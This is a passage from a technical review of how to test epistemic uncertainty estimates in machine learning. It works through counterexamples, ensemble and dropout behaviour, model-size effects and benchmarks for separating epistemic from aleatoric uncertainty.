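Many of the failures occurred with little data, where the scores were too low to begin with. If all members of an ensemble start with nearly the same output, their disagreement stays low until training moves them apart. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards less extreme probabilities, pulls the outputs closer together and makes this worse.

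The conflictual ensemble is the researchers' own remedy. Each member is trained to slightly favour a different class, as if the training set contained one made-up example of that class for every twenty real ones. This makes the members disagree more when data are scarce, so the method's high pass rate partly confirms that the training had its intended effect. The average score on CIFAR-10 was 0.507 for the conflictual ensemble and 0.102 for the ordinary one, but the test cannot show which is closer to the correct value.

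Fellaji and colleagues conclude that the failures must come from poor approximations to the posterior, because the exact score satisfies the theorem. This doesn't quite follow, because they averaged over test images, while the theorem averages over possible training labels. One unusual batch of labels can raise the score on many images at once. Still, chance alone is unlikely to explain why an ensemble fails more than half of the steps on CIFAR-10.

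### A score that training data cannot reduce

Young constructs a case in which the correct curve is flat. There are two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and the label at input 1 equals a hidden fair coin flip J. Labels at input 0 are separate fair coin flips, independent of J, and all the training data come from input 0. The score at input 1, which is the mutual information between J and the label there, therefore stays at ln 2 (0.693 nats) however many training labels are added. A single label from input 1 would reveal J and lower the score to 0.

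This case is consistent with the theorem. The training labels carry no information about the label at input 1, so the average fall is zero, as it was at (0, 1) in the reference model.

In a noisier version, the label at input 1 matches J only 90% of the time, so the score starts at 0.368. This is the same problem as the coin with a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. The first label from input 1 lowers the score to 0.146, and the second lowers it to 0.083 on average. Labels from input 0 still have no effect.

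Real training sets may contain a few examples from the neglected region. Young proves that the score then eventually falls to zero, but possibly very slowly. If one training label in a thousand comes from input 1, the bound guarantees an average score of at least 0.092 for any training set of up to 781 labels. The exact average at 781 labels is about 0.23. The curve can therefore stay well above zero at all the training set sizes a tester can try, even though enough data from the same source would remove the uncertainty.

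### The dispute over reducibility

Young uses the coin to argue that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. One equates it with the mutual information term, and the other with the part of uncertainty that disappears with more training data. In the noiseless coin problem, all the uncertainty is epistemic under the first definition, but none of it is under the second, so it would have to be aleatoric. But anyone who knew J could predict the label perfectly, which would be impossible if the uncertainty were aleatoric.

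One reply is that "reducible" means reducible by some data, not necessarily by more data from the same source. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but points out that reducibility then depends on what data someone can collect. Young therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a part that more data from the same source would remove and a part that only data from other sources would remove.

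According to Young, few researchers would defend the narrower definition if asked, but many rely on it in practice. Some active-learning systems respond to a high score by collecting more examples from the usual source, which would be wasted effort in the coin problem. Researchers also validate new scores by showing that the scores fall as the training set grows. Young notes that Hüllermeier and Waegeman had already asked what "reducible" means before adopting the criterion.

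*JUCAL* raises a related difficulty with time series, where what "more data" means depends on what counts as one training observation. If each measurement along a path is an observation, the uncertainty that more frequent measurements would remove is epistemic. Researchers therefore need to agree on what counts as an observation before they can say which uncertainty more data should reduce.

Defining epistemic uncertainty by what the model has not learned avoids the contradiction. Whether more data reduces this uncertainty is then a separate question, and the tester has to specify where the new labels come from before predicting how the score should change.

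### Why a correct score can rise

Young's second example uses a Gaussian process with two candidate kernels, and the unknown J is now the choice of kernel. The kernels agree on the training inputs, which lie between −3 and 3, but give the function different amplitudes outside that range. At an input of 4, the mutual information between J and the query's label rose from 0.01154 nats with 2 training labels to 0.01446 with 32. Young averaged over 2,000 simulated datasets for each of ten seeds, and the mutual information rose with every increase in the number of labels.

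A simpler example shows why. Suppose the function's value at the query is a × g. The training labels measure g, which has a standard normal prior, with a noise variance of 1. The amplitude a is 1 or 2 with equal probability and does not affect the training labels. After n labels, g has a posterior variance of 1/(1 + n) and a posterior mean m, and the variance of the function at the query is

2.5/(1 + n) + 0.25m².

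The first term comes from not knowing g and the second from not knowing a. The average of m² over possible datasets is n/(1 + n), which gives the values in the table.

| Training labels | Variance from not knowing a | Variance from not knowing g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| 99 | 0.2475 | 0.025 | 0.2725 |

Before any data arrive, both amplitudes give a mean prediction of 0. If the data show that g is about 1, their mean predictions become about 1 and 2, so the part of the variance due to a rises even as the total falls.

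This reconciles Young's result with the theorem of Fellaji and colleagues. The average fall in the theorem requires labels to be independent given the unknown quantity. If the unknown is the whole function, here both a and g, this condition holds and the total score falls on average. If the unknown is only the amplitude or the kernel, the labels still depend on the same g, so I(Y; Y′ | Θ) in the proof is nonzero and can exceed I(Y; Y′).

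Both papers use the same identity in different forms. Young writes the average fall as I(J; Y′) − I(J; Y′ | Y). The first term is zero when training labels carry no information about J, so on average the score can only stay the same or rise. Young's general definition of a prediction problem also requires labels to be independent given J. The coin meets this requirement, but the Gaussian process does not.

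The choice of unknown also affects the aleatoric estimate. If only a counts as epistemic, the variance from not knowing g is counted in the aleatoric part, which falls from 2.5 to 0.025 in the table, so a test that expects aleatoric uncertainty to stay constant would fail. The usual variance score of a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel covers the whole function and does not depend on the label values, so it should never rise when the tester adds a label.

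### Ensemble collapse under training

A falling curve can also be wrong. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on simulated versions of the noisy coin problem. In each simulated task, a network received 12 labels from input 0 and learned to predict the label at input 1. The correct score was 0.368 throughout, but the ensemble's mutual information fell from 0.231 after 10 training steps to 0.00035 after 30,000.

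The members stopped disagreeing because they all learned the same best prediction. At input 1, a prediction of 0.5 minimizes expected logarithmic loss, since J is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the 12 labels give no information about J. If the ensemble represented the posterior, half its members would predict 0.1 and the other half 0.9, which would give the correct score.

In this experiment, more training meant more simulated tasks, not more labels for one task, so the result applies most directly to models such as TabPFN, which are pretrained on many synthetic datasets. An ensemble trained on one dataset can fail differently. In the linear case above, its variance away from the data depended on the scale of the starting weights. The collapsed ensemble would pass a test that only requires the score to fall, but would fail one that checks the score's exact value.

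### Young's finite-sample test

Young also proposes a statistical test of whether data from the usual source can reduce the score at a query. The null hypothesis is that the training labels carry no information about J. Under this hypothesis, the average score cannot fall, so a large enough fall is evidence against it.

The tester simulates m datasets of a small size and m datasets of a larger size, calculates the exact score for each and compares the two averages. With M candidate kernels, each score lies between 0 and ln M. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded values is likely to stray from its expectation, gives a margin of

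t = ln M × √(ln(2/α)/(2m))

for each average. Rejecting the hypothesis only when the fall exceeds 2t keeps the probability of a false rejection at or below α. With two kernels, 8,000 datasets of each size and α = 0.05, the margin is 0.693 × √(3.689/16,000), or 0.01052. The threshold is twice that, 0.02105.

Young ran the test on two controls with 2 and 24 training labels and a query at 8. In the first control, the two kernels agreed on the training inputs, so the score should not fall. The difference between the averages was zero to five decimal places, and none of ten tests rejected the hypothesis. In the second, the kernels had output variances of 1 and 4, which the training labels could distinguish. The score fell by 0.0359 on average, and all ten tests rejected the hypothesis.

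The test can show that uncertainty is reducible but not that it is irreducible, because a score that falls by less than the threshold may still be falling slowly. Lowering the threshold to 0.005 would require about 142,000 datasets of each size. The result also depends on which sizes are compared. With two kernels that differed in how quickly the function varied, the score at moderately distant queries rose up to about 12 labels and then fell, so comparing 2 labels with 12 would miss the fall.

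The guarantee also requires a known prior and exact scores. A tester who used ensemble disagreement instead could mistake a collapse in that disagreement for a real reduction in uncertainty.

### Duplicated data and dropout

An easier check is to copy every row of the training set and retrain the estimator. An estimator that treats rows as independent observations should become more certain. In the reference model, going from 9 rows to 18 lowers the exact variance at (1, 0) from 0.1 to 1/19, or about 0.053. The check only shows whether the estimator takes the number of observations into account. The lower variance is not more accurate, because copied rows add no new evidence.

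The check comes from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* by Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), who prove that Monte Carlo dropout fails it. Training with a fixed dropout rate minimises an average loss over the examples. Copying every example leaves that average unchanged, so the best weights and the spread of the predictions also stay the same. Osband and colleagues call the result "somewhat contrived", but it means that dropout gives the same uncertainty whether the training data contain each example once or many times.

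The same argument applies to an ordinary ensemble whose members minimise an average loss. The tester should keep the number of training steps fixed, because doubling the rows would otherwise double the amount of training in each pass through the data.

Osband had argued in a 2016 workshop paper that the dropout distribution does not concentrate as data accumulate. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, corrected and extended the derivation. They consider a model whose output is the sum of K weights, each of which dropout removes with probability q. If training makes all the weights equal and minimises the squared error to labels with mean ȳ, the variance of the output is

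Kq(1 − q)ȳ² / (K(1 − q) + q)².

The number of labels does not appear in this formula. The variance depends on the dropout rate, the size of the model and the square of the average label, so adding a constant to every label changes the score.

With K = 500, q = 0.2 and ȳ = 10, the formula gives 0.050. Verdoja and Kyrki measured 0.058, and 0.076 with noisier labels. They attribute the differences to sampling, but their million draws should give an error of only about 0.1%. Unequal weights are a more likely cause, because they increase the variance. The experiments kept the number of labels fixed, so only the derivation supports the claim that the variance does not depend on that number.

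Kendall and Gal's curve can fall even though their networks used a fixed dropout rate of 0.2, because new images change the average loss and therefore the learned weights. This can reduce the spread even if the method does not count observations. Exact copies of the old images would not change the average loss, so a dropout network can pass the nested-subset test and fail the duplication check.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, agree that a fixed dropout rate is a problem and let training choose the rate. Their loss includes a penalty that favours rates near 0.5. The penalty is divided by the number of training examples, so it weakens as data accumulate. When they fitted a noisy straight line with datasets of 10 to 10,000 points, the epistemic standard deviation fell as the dataset grew, and the chosen rates fell from near 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.4. Osband and colleagues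 object that this method does not guarantee how quickly the uncertainty falls or how close it is to the exact value.

Their own remedy gives exact results for linear models with Gaussian noise. Each member of an ensemble receives labels with fresh random noise added and a penalty that pulls its weights towards its own draw from the prior. In the reference model, if a member's noisy labels are ỹᵢ and its prior draw for w₁ is u, training gives

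w₁ = (Σᵢ ỹᵢ + u)/(n + 1).

The n noise terms and the prior draw each have variance 1, so the variance across members is (n + 1)/(n + 1)², or 1/(n + 1), as in the exact posterior. The weight w₂ stays at its prior draw in each member, so its variance across members remains 1.

In this method, the duplication check can catch the mistake of adding noise before copying the rows. Both copies of a row then have the same noise, and the variance with nine original labels is 37/361, or 0.102, instead of 0.053.

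### Falling curves as validation

Evidential networks show why the level of the curve matters as well as its direction. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, prove that several common training objectives fit a target distribution that does not depend on the number of training examples. For two equally likely classes and a uniform prior, the target's variance is 1/(4(ν + 3)), where the training objective sets the constant ν. An exact Bayesian learner with n labels, half from each class, has a variance of 1/(4(n + 3)).

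With unlimited data, the evidential network therefore behaves as if it had seen exactly ν labels at every input. If ν is 1, its variance levels off at 0.0625 instead of approaching zero. The variance can still fall while the network learns to match the target, so the tester should compare its final level with the exact value.

Recent papers still treat a drop in the score with more training data as validation. *JANUS* (Racicot, 2026) introduces a system that generates synthetic tables using decision trees with a Dirichlet distribution at each leaf. When the system was trained on 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of a wine dataset, the average epistemic score fell from 0.167 to 0.089, and the correlation between the score and training set size was −0.958. Racicot concludes that the score correctly captures the model's ignorance.

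A score of 1/n that ignores the input would fall by 60% over the same four sizes, with a correlation of −0.965. The formula in *JANUS* also adds the number of training examples in each leaf to the parameters of its Dirichlet distribution, so some decline is built in. A stronger test would withhold one type of wine, add more examples of the others and check that the score stays high for the withheld type until examples of it are added.

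## Checking the response to a larger model

A tester can also keep the training data fixed and enlarge the model, for example by widening a network's layers. Alongside their data principle, Fellaji and colleagues propose a model principle: a model that contains another as a special case should report at least as much epistemic uncertainty at every input. Most of the estimators they tested reported less uncertainty for larger models. Researchers disagree about the cause, but part of the problem is that the principle's conditions are easy to break by accident.

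### The definition of a submodel

The intuition, which comes from overfitting, is that a larger model can fit the same data in more ways, so more functions remain plausible and their predictions should spread further apart. Fellaji and colleagues also argue that explaining a Bayesian model's output requires summarising all the plausible functions, which takes longer when they differ more. A restricted version of a model should never need a longer explanation than the full version, so its uncertainty score should not be higher.

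Model A is a submodel of model B if B has all of A's parameters θ plus some extra parameters θ′, and some fixed value of θ′ meets two conditions:

- With θ′ at that value, B computes the same function as A for every θ.
- A's prior for θ equals B's prior for θ given that value of θ′.

If B's prior treats the parameters as independent, the second condition means that the shared parameters have the same prior in both models.

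In the reference model, fixing w₂ at 0 gives a submodel with variance a²/(1 + n). With nine labels, both models score 0.1 at (1, 0), while at (0, 1) the submodel scores 0 and the full model scores 1. Linear regression with Gaussian weights and noise always satisfies the principle. Fixing the extra weights gives the variance conditional on them. This conditional variance is the same for all values of those weights, so by the law of total variance it cannot exceed the full variance.

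Exact inference in other models can violate the principle. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + 0.4st, where s is −1 or 1, t is 0 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. Fixing t at 1 gives a submodel identical to the coin in the previous section, which had a score of 0.368 nats. The full model's score is only 0.184 nats, because the added candidates, those with t = 0, all give heads a probability of 0.5, which is also the average prediction.

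Fellaji and colleagues say that mutual information satisfies the principle only on average. By the chain rule,

I(Y; θ, θ′) = I(Y; θ′) + I(Y; θ | θ′).

The last term averages the submodels' scores, weighted by the posterior probability of each value of θ′. The coin's two submodels score 0.368 and 0, which average 0.184. Fellaji and colleagues concede that this average helps little in comparing a model with one particular submodel, which is the comparison a tester makes.

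### Experiments on model size

In their experiments on nested subsets, Fellaji and colleagues also widened the networks' two hidden layers in steps, from 128 and 64 units to 2,048 and 1,024. The table shows how often the wider of two networks one step apart in width had the higher average mutual information on the test images.

| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0% | 0% | 11.54% |
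| Monte Carlo dropout with label smoothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Evidential network | 5.77% | 15.38% | 5.77% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0% | 17.30% | 15.38% |
| Conflictual ensemble | 96.15% | 98.08% | 100% |

If width had no effect, random variation would produce a rate of about 50%. The much lower rates for the first four methods therefore show that their scores fall systematically.

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, describe the same problem in similar networks. On MNIST, the score fell as the network grew, for both ensembles and dropout. On CIFAR-10, large networks trained on few images had low scores, where they expected the highest. They call this the "hole". The highest scores formed a diagonal band from small networks with few images to large networks with many. Accuracy did not fall as the networks grew, so poor classification does not explain the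 result.

The hole also affected detection of unfamiliar images. Large networks trained on few CIFAR-10 images often gave SVHN house numbers lower uncertainty scores than CIFAR-10 test images, so the score did worse than random guessing. The hole does not explain why the same happened with small networks trained on many images.

Other architectures give mixed results. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) compared four ResNet image classifiers with 11.7 to 60.2 million parameters. The score rose with size under IVON, a training method that learns a normal distribution over the weights, but not under Monte Carlo dropout. In vision transformers with dropout, the score fell slowly as the models grew. These are not strict tests of the principle, since ResNet-18 uses a different type of block from ResNet-50 and so is not a special case of it. But the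 ResNet results show that whether the score rises with size can depend on the estimator, even when the architectures are the same.

### The conflictual loss

The conflictual ensemble, which Fellaji and colleagues designed to satisfy the data principle, also satisfied the model principle in almost every comparison. The member that favours class c minimises

L_c = −Σ [ln P(y | x) + λ ln P(c | x)],

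where the sum runs over the training examples (x, y) and λ is 0.05. Fellaji and colleagues did not expect such a good result on model size. They suggest that larger networks amplify the disagreement the loss introduces, but leave the explanation open.

The change did not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, accuracy averaged 61.84% over all network and training set sizes, against 61.62% for an ordinary ensemble. The conflictual score also separated familiar from unfamiliar images better on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 74.2% against 69.1%. The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar image scores higher than a random familiar one. On MNIST, the conflictual score's AUROC was lower, at 86.2% against 88.3%. It was also worse at identifying misclassified images on SVHN, with an AUROC of 78.2% against 82.6%.

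The size of the score can still be wrong, because the number of made-up examples grows in proportion to the number of real ones, so their influence never fades. Suppose the networks can fit any function and have unlimited data without label noise. For an image of class y, the member that favours another class c minimises its loss by giving c a probability of 0.05/1.05, or 0.048, and y the rest. With ten classes and one member for each, the mutual information is 0.099 nats, even though there is nothing left to learn. A tester should therefore check both that the score rises with model size and that it approaches zero when data are plentiful.

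### Ensembles of ensembles

*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) offers a possible explanation for the falling scores. If a large network averages the outputs of many internal sub-models, separately trained copies will agree because each has already averaged out the disagreement among its sub-models.

The effect is easy to calculate for explicit ensembles. Suppose each model gives a class a probability of 0.1 or 0.9 with equal chance, so a large ensemble has a mutual information of 0.368 nats. If the tester averages the models in pairs and compares the pairs, the score falls to 0.184, and with groups of ten it falls to 0.033. The models haven't changed. The rest of the disagreement is now within the groups, since by the chain rule the disagreement between groups and the average disagreement within them add up to the total.

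Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As he combined them into larger groups, the mutual information between the groups fell on unfamiliar images, and it became slightly worse at detecting them. Random forests, which are ensembles of decision trees, behaved similarly on a small regression problem.

He then trained ensembles of ten fully connected networks on MNIST and widened the networks up to 128 times. The average mutual information on the test images fell from 0.0397 to 0.0096, while accuracy stayed between 98% and 98.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images that the networks had not seen, the average fell from 0.228 to 0.110. However, the ratio of the Fashion-MNIST average to the MNIST average doubled, and the AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.848. A threshold chosen for the narrow networks would therefore miss many unfamiliar images when applied to the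 wide ones, even though the ranking had improved.

To look for the hidden sub-models, Kirsch took one network widened 64-fold and trained ten masks that each kept a different part of its weights. The masks had to differ as much as possible while keeping the training loss low. The resulting ensemble had nearly the same mutual information as ten separately trained networks of that width. But the mutual information at that width was only about a quarter of that of the narrowest networks, so the masks did not recover the disagreement lost through widening. Some of the disagreement they did produce may also come from training them to differ, rather than from sub-models that were already there.

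A second experiment used pretrained image classifiers. These networks compute features for many regions of an image and average them before classifying. Kirsch removed the averaging and treated the predictions for different regions as an ensemble. For ResNet models with the largest of these ensembles, rejecting images by mutual information improved accuracy on the remaining images more than rejecting them by the original network's entropy. However, calibration was worse, and results varied with the architecture. Regions can also disagree because they show different objects, which need not mean the model lacks knowledge.

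Kirsch says his results are consistent with implicit ensembling but do not prove it. He also cites the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he says all random starts lead to the same function, but he calls the connection speculative. The theory does not generally imply that all random starts lead to the same function, because training removes the random differences between networks only where the data constrain the output, as in the linear ensembles that Young analysed.

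### The prior has to stay the same

The second condition in the definition of a submodel is easy to break when widening a network. For example, if a linear model has d features that all equal 1, its prediction is the sum of d independent weights. Before training, the prediction has variance d if each weight has prior variance 1, but variance 1 for every d if each weight has prior variance 1/d. The table also shows the exact variance after training on nine labels with a noise variance of 1.

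| Features | Weight variance 1, no data | Weight variance 1, nine labels | Weight variance 1/d, no data | Weight variance 1/d, nine labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.110 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.111 | 1 | 0.1 |

A flat curve is correct in the last two columns. The smaller model's weights have a different prior there, so it is not a submodel of the larger one and the principle does not apply. If the variance were 1/d², the exact score would fall as the model grew. Even with a fixed weight variance, nine labels reduce the rise in the score from a factor of 100 to 11%, which would be hard to detect in a small ensemble.

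Common initialisation schemes use the 1/d scaling, which gives each weight a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs to its layer. This keeps the outputs at a similar scale at every width. Radford Neal showed in the 1990s that a Bayesian network with one hidden layer and suitably scaled weights approaches a fixed Gaussian process as it widens. The network's exact uncertainty score therefore levels off.

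Whether this objection applies to Fellaji and colleagues' experiments depends on what counts as the prior. They treat the penalty on large weights as equivalent to a prior, so if the penalty is the same at every width, the shared weights have the same prior. But where there are no data, an ensemble's spread depends on its starting weights, which common initialization schemes make smaller as the network widens. The networks also failed the test without the penalty, when the starting weights were the only obvious substitute for a prior.

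Prior scaling can explain a flat curve more easily than the steep falls in these experiments. When the features are uncorrelated, the noise variance is 1, and the weights have variance 1/d, Fellaji and colleagues' variance formula becomes d/(d + n). With 90 labels, going from one feature to ten raises the score from 0.011 to 0.1, because the added features differ from one another and the same labels must determine more weights. The correct curve therefore depends on the features as well as the prior.

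For a fair comparison, the tester should give the narrow network's shared weights the same starting variance and penalty as the wide network's. Measuring both scores before training also helps, because any difference then comes entirely from the starting distribution.

### Uncertain weights and a settled function

Even when the prior is right, extra freedom in the weights does not always carry over to the predictions. *On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (Rügamer, 2026) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer and more units than the true function needs.

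A surplus unit can produce part of another unit's output. Suppose the true function contains a unit with input weights u and output weight z. Two units can replace it, one with weights √c·u and √c·z and the other with √(1 − c)·u and √(1 − c)·z. The first contributes a fraction c of the original output and the second contributes the rest. The total output and the sum of the squared weights are the same for every c between 0 and 1, so neither the likelihood nor the density under a Gaussian prior depends on c.

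The posterior for c therefore stays spread out even with unlimited data. With five input features and one unit's contribution split between two units, Rügamer's result gives c a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.19. The variance of the prediction is zero because every value of c gives the same function. He tested the theory with up to 16,384 training examples on networks of 5 to 40 hidden units, where five were enough. The sampled shares closely matched the predicted distribution.

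Rügamer counts the remaining spread in the weights as epistemic uncertainty and proposes measuring it with their total variance. This spread matters for methods that use the weights directly, such as those that decide which weights to protect when a network learns a new task, but it is not uncertainty about a prediction. A score based on the variance of the weights could rise with model size even when all the plausible networks make the same prediction for every input.

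His proofs cover one hidden layer and a Gaussian prior, and deeper networks have further redundancies. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks? (2026)* reports a similar pattern in networks that learn from graphs, where separately trained ensemble members had different weights but computed nearly the same function, even in standard architectures. Copies of a model can therefore agree even when the model is not very large.

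### Large language models

A falling score can also accompany a real improvement. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) measured disagreement in several families of public language models and in small models they trained themselves. Their main measure, the spread, is the average loss of the ensemble members minus the loss of their combined prediction. Mutual information showed similar trends.

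According to the fitted curves for the public families, the spread falls by 24% to 37% for each tenfold increase in parameters. The reducible loss, the part of a model's loss that a perfect predictor would avoid, falls faster, by 36% to 51%. Disagreement therefore accounts for a growing share of the remaining error. How quickly this share grows is uncertain, because the researchers had to estimate the loss of a perfect predictor of text, which nobody knows.

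Ravanbakhsh and colleagues attribute the rest of the error to limited capacity. If no model of a given size can represent the true function, all the members share the resulting error and their disagreement cannot measure it. For a simple case in the reference model, suppose the training set has nine labels at (1, 0) and nine at (0, 1). At (0, 1), the full model's score and its expected squared error are both 0.1. The submodel with w₂ fixed at 0 has a score of 0 there, but its expected squared error under the full model's prior is 1.

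In this example, the larger model has the higher score and the smaller error. In the language models, disagreement and error both fall with size. A tester therefore cannot tell whether an estimator is working only from whether its score rises or falls with model size, and should plot an estimate of the error beside the score.

Forcing more disagreement did not solve the problem. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues added a penalty to encourage diversity, the spread rose at every model size, but the individual members became worse, which largely cancelled any extra gain from combining them. It would be useful to check whether the members of conflictual ensembles also become worse, since a higher score may partly reflect errors that the training method introduced.

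The ensemble members also have to be made the same way at every model size. Training several large language models from scratch is expensive, so engineers often start from one partly trained model and continue its training in several ways. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' fitted curve predicts that splitting halfway through training loses about 63% of the spread between independently trained models. From the same late starting point, training low-rank adapters (small additions to a model's existing weights) instead of all the weights reduced the spread by a further factor of two to four. If a tester trains the small models separately but builds the large ensemble from adapters, the score may fall even if model size has no effect.

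## Checking the response to label noise

The next test changes the training labels but keeps the inputs and the model fixed. The tester trains the estimator on clean labels, retrains it on copies of the dataset with more and more wrong labels, and records the epistemic and aleatoric scores at the same queries. The aleatoric score should rise because the labels have become harder to predict. In the usual form of the test, the epistemic score should stay the same. The tester then removes training examples, which should raise the epistemic score and leave the aleatoric score unchanged. Researchers call two scores disentangled if each responds only to its own kind of uncertainty.

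*Uncertainty quantification of molecular property prediction with Bayesian neural networks* (2019) states the usual expectation that, in theory, noise in the data should not increase epistemic uncertainty. The experiment used a chemical property that software computes exactly from a formula, so the researchers controlled all the noise. When they added more noise to 97,287 training labels, the aleatoric uncertainty rose and the epistemic uncertainty changed slightly. They guessed that the randomness of training caused this change, but the epistemic uncertainty would have changed even if it had been calculated exactly.

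### Noisier labels teach less

If the noise in the reference model has variance σ² instead of 1, Bayes' rule gives w₁ a variance of 1/(1 + n/σ²) after n labels. The larger σ² is, the less precisely nine labels determine w₁. The table shows the exact scores.

| Labels at (1, 0) | Noise variance | Variance at (1, 0) | Mutual information at (1, 0) | Variance at (0, 1) | Mutual information at (0, 1) |
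|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.048 | 1 | 0.347 |
| 9 | 4 | 0.308 | 0.037 | 1 | 0.112 |
| 36 | 4 | 0.1 | 0.012 | 1 | 0.112 |

Raising the noise variance from 1 to 4 triples the epistemic variance at (1, 0), so a test that requires it to stay at 0.1 would reject a correct calculation. Increasing the number of labels from 9 to 36 brings it back to 0.1. The average of four labels with noise variance 4 has noise variance 1, so 36 of the noisier labels provide as much information about w₁ as nine of the cleaner ones. The test should therefore hold the information in the data, n/σ², fixed instead of the number of labels. The epistemic variance at (0, 1) doesn't change with the noise, because none of the labels contain information about w₂.

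Mutual information, by contrast, falls when the query label becomes noisier, because here it equals ½ ln(1 + v/σ²), where v is the epistemic variance and σ² is the noise variance of the query label. At (0, 1) it drops by two-thirds, although the uncertainty about w₂ is unchanged. To keep it constant in the fair test, a tester has to make only the training labels noisier and compute the score for a query label with the original noise.

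For a classifier, the variance left after n labels at one input is about p(1 − p)/n, where p is the probability of a positive label. If noise moves p from 0.9 to 0.5, keeping the variance constant takes 2.8 times as many labels, and if p starts at 0.99, it takes 25 times as many. Because the increase depends on p, no single dataset size can match the information at every input. Mutual information can be compared at a fixed number of labels with almost no correction, since with many labels it is about 1/(2n) whatever p is. For example, a learner with a uniform prior has a mutual information of 0.0042 nats after 98 labels in one class and 0.0050 nats after 98 labels split evenly, but its variance is 25 times as large in the second case.

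### Correlated scores in the 2024 benchmark

In the first large benchmark of disentanglement, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared nineteen methods on thirteen tasks, using the image datasets ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a second-order distribution and so yield both an epistemic and an aleatoric score. The researchers measured how similarly the two scores ranked the test images. On ImageNet, the rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods, and on CIFAR-10 it was at least 0.88 for eleven of them. They concluded that the usual formulas do not separate the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

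Estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should correlate somewhat on ImageNet, because ambiguous images are rarer there than clear ones, so a network learns less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues put this expected correlation at no more than 0.45, by correlating people's disagreement over the labels with an epistemic score from the models. Their estimate may be too low, since errors in either measurement weaken a correlation. Noisier labels also leave more epistemic uncertainty when every input has the same number of labels. If the reference model receives nine labels at (1, 0) with noise variance 1 and nine at (0, 1) with noise variance 4, the exact epistemic variance is 0.1 at the first input and 0.308 at the second.

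A low correlation is not evidence of success either, since two lists of random numbers would also be almost uncorrelated. The benchmark's most promising pair, an ordinary classifier's uncertainty and a feature-distance score, had a correlation of 0.15. The distance score was the best at detecting corrupted images and did not correlate with people's disagreement. But its training had included corruptions of the same severity as the test, and it was no longer the best at the next severity level.

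### Four criteria for disentanglement

Two years later, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, rejected correlation as a measure of disentanglement. If the true uncertainties are correlated across a dataset, good estimates of them must be correlated too. They proposed changing one uncertainty at a time and checking four conditions:

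- The aleatoric score follows changes in aleatoric uncertainty.
- The epistemic score follows changes in epistemic uncertainty.
- The aleatoric score ignores changes in epistemic uncertainty.
- The epistemic score ignores changes in aleatoric uncertainty.

They call the first two conditions consistency and the last two orthogonality. Most earlier evaluations checked only consistency. Total uncertainty rises both when labels become noisier and when data become scarcer, so an estimator could pass those evaluations by reporting total uncertainty as both its aleatoric and its epistemic estimate.

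De Jong and colleagues changed epistemic uncertainty by training on seven subsets, from 1% to 100% of the data, and aleatoric uncertainty by shuffling between 0% and 100% of the labels in steps of 10%. They used two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a table of wine measurements and a set of brain recordings. In each experiment, they used the loss of accuracy as a proxy for the true change in uncertainty. Their summary measure, the Uncertainty Disentanglement Error, averages four distances between a score's correlation with lost accuracy and its ideal value, which is 1 for the consistency conditions and 0 for the orthogonality conditions. A perfect result is 0, and reporting total uncertainty as both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty gives about 0.5.

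The table shows the average error over the four datasets. Flipout draws the weights of a network's last layers from learned normal distributions, and DropConnect switches off random weights instead of whole units.

| Method | Mutual information and average entropy | Gaussian logits |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.460 | 0.729 |
| DropConnect | 0.459 | 0.564 |
| Flipout | 0.363 | 0.507 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.434 | 0.590 |

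De Jong and colleagues name ensembles as the best method, although Flipout has the lowest average.

The Gaussian-logit method predicts a mean and a variance for each class's logit. To compute its epistemic score, it takes the variance of the predicted means across the draws, samples logits with that variance, converts them to probabilities and computes the entropy of their average. If every draw predicts the same equal logits, the variance is zero but the entropy is at its maximum, so the score fails the zero-at-certainty test. Label noise pulls the logits together, which raises the score even when the networks agree. This is consistent with the results, where the score's correlation with accuracy lost to label noise averaged more than 0.9 for every method.

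In the reverse experiment, the aleatoric score failed. In most cases it rose as the training set grew, with a correlation of −0.902 between the score and lost accuracy for the CIFAR-10 ensemble. This may be because De Jong and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so a network with 1% of the data saw each image a hundred times as often and could memorise it, which makes predictions look noise-free. When they trained on a small artificial dataset without this adjustment, the networks underfitted and their aleatoric estimates were too high instead. *JUCAL* had better results on this half of the test. As the training set grew, the epistemic estimate fell on all six datasets with one version of its calibrated ensembles and on five of the six with another. The aleatoric estimate usually did not decline systematically.

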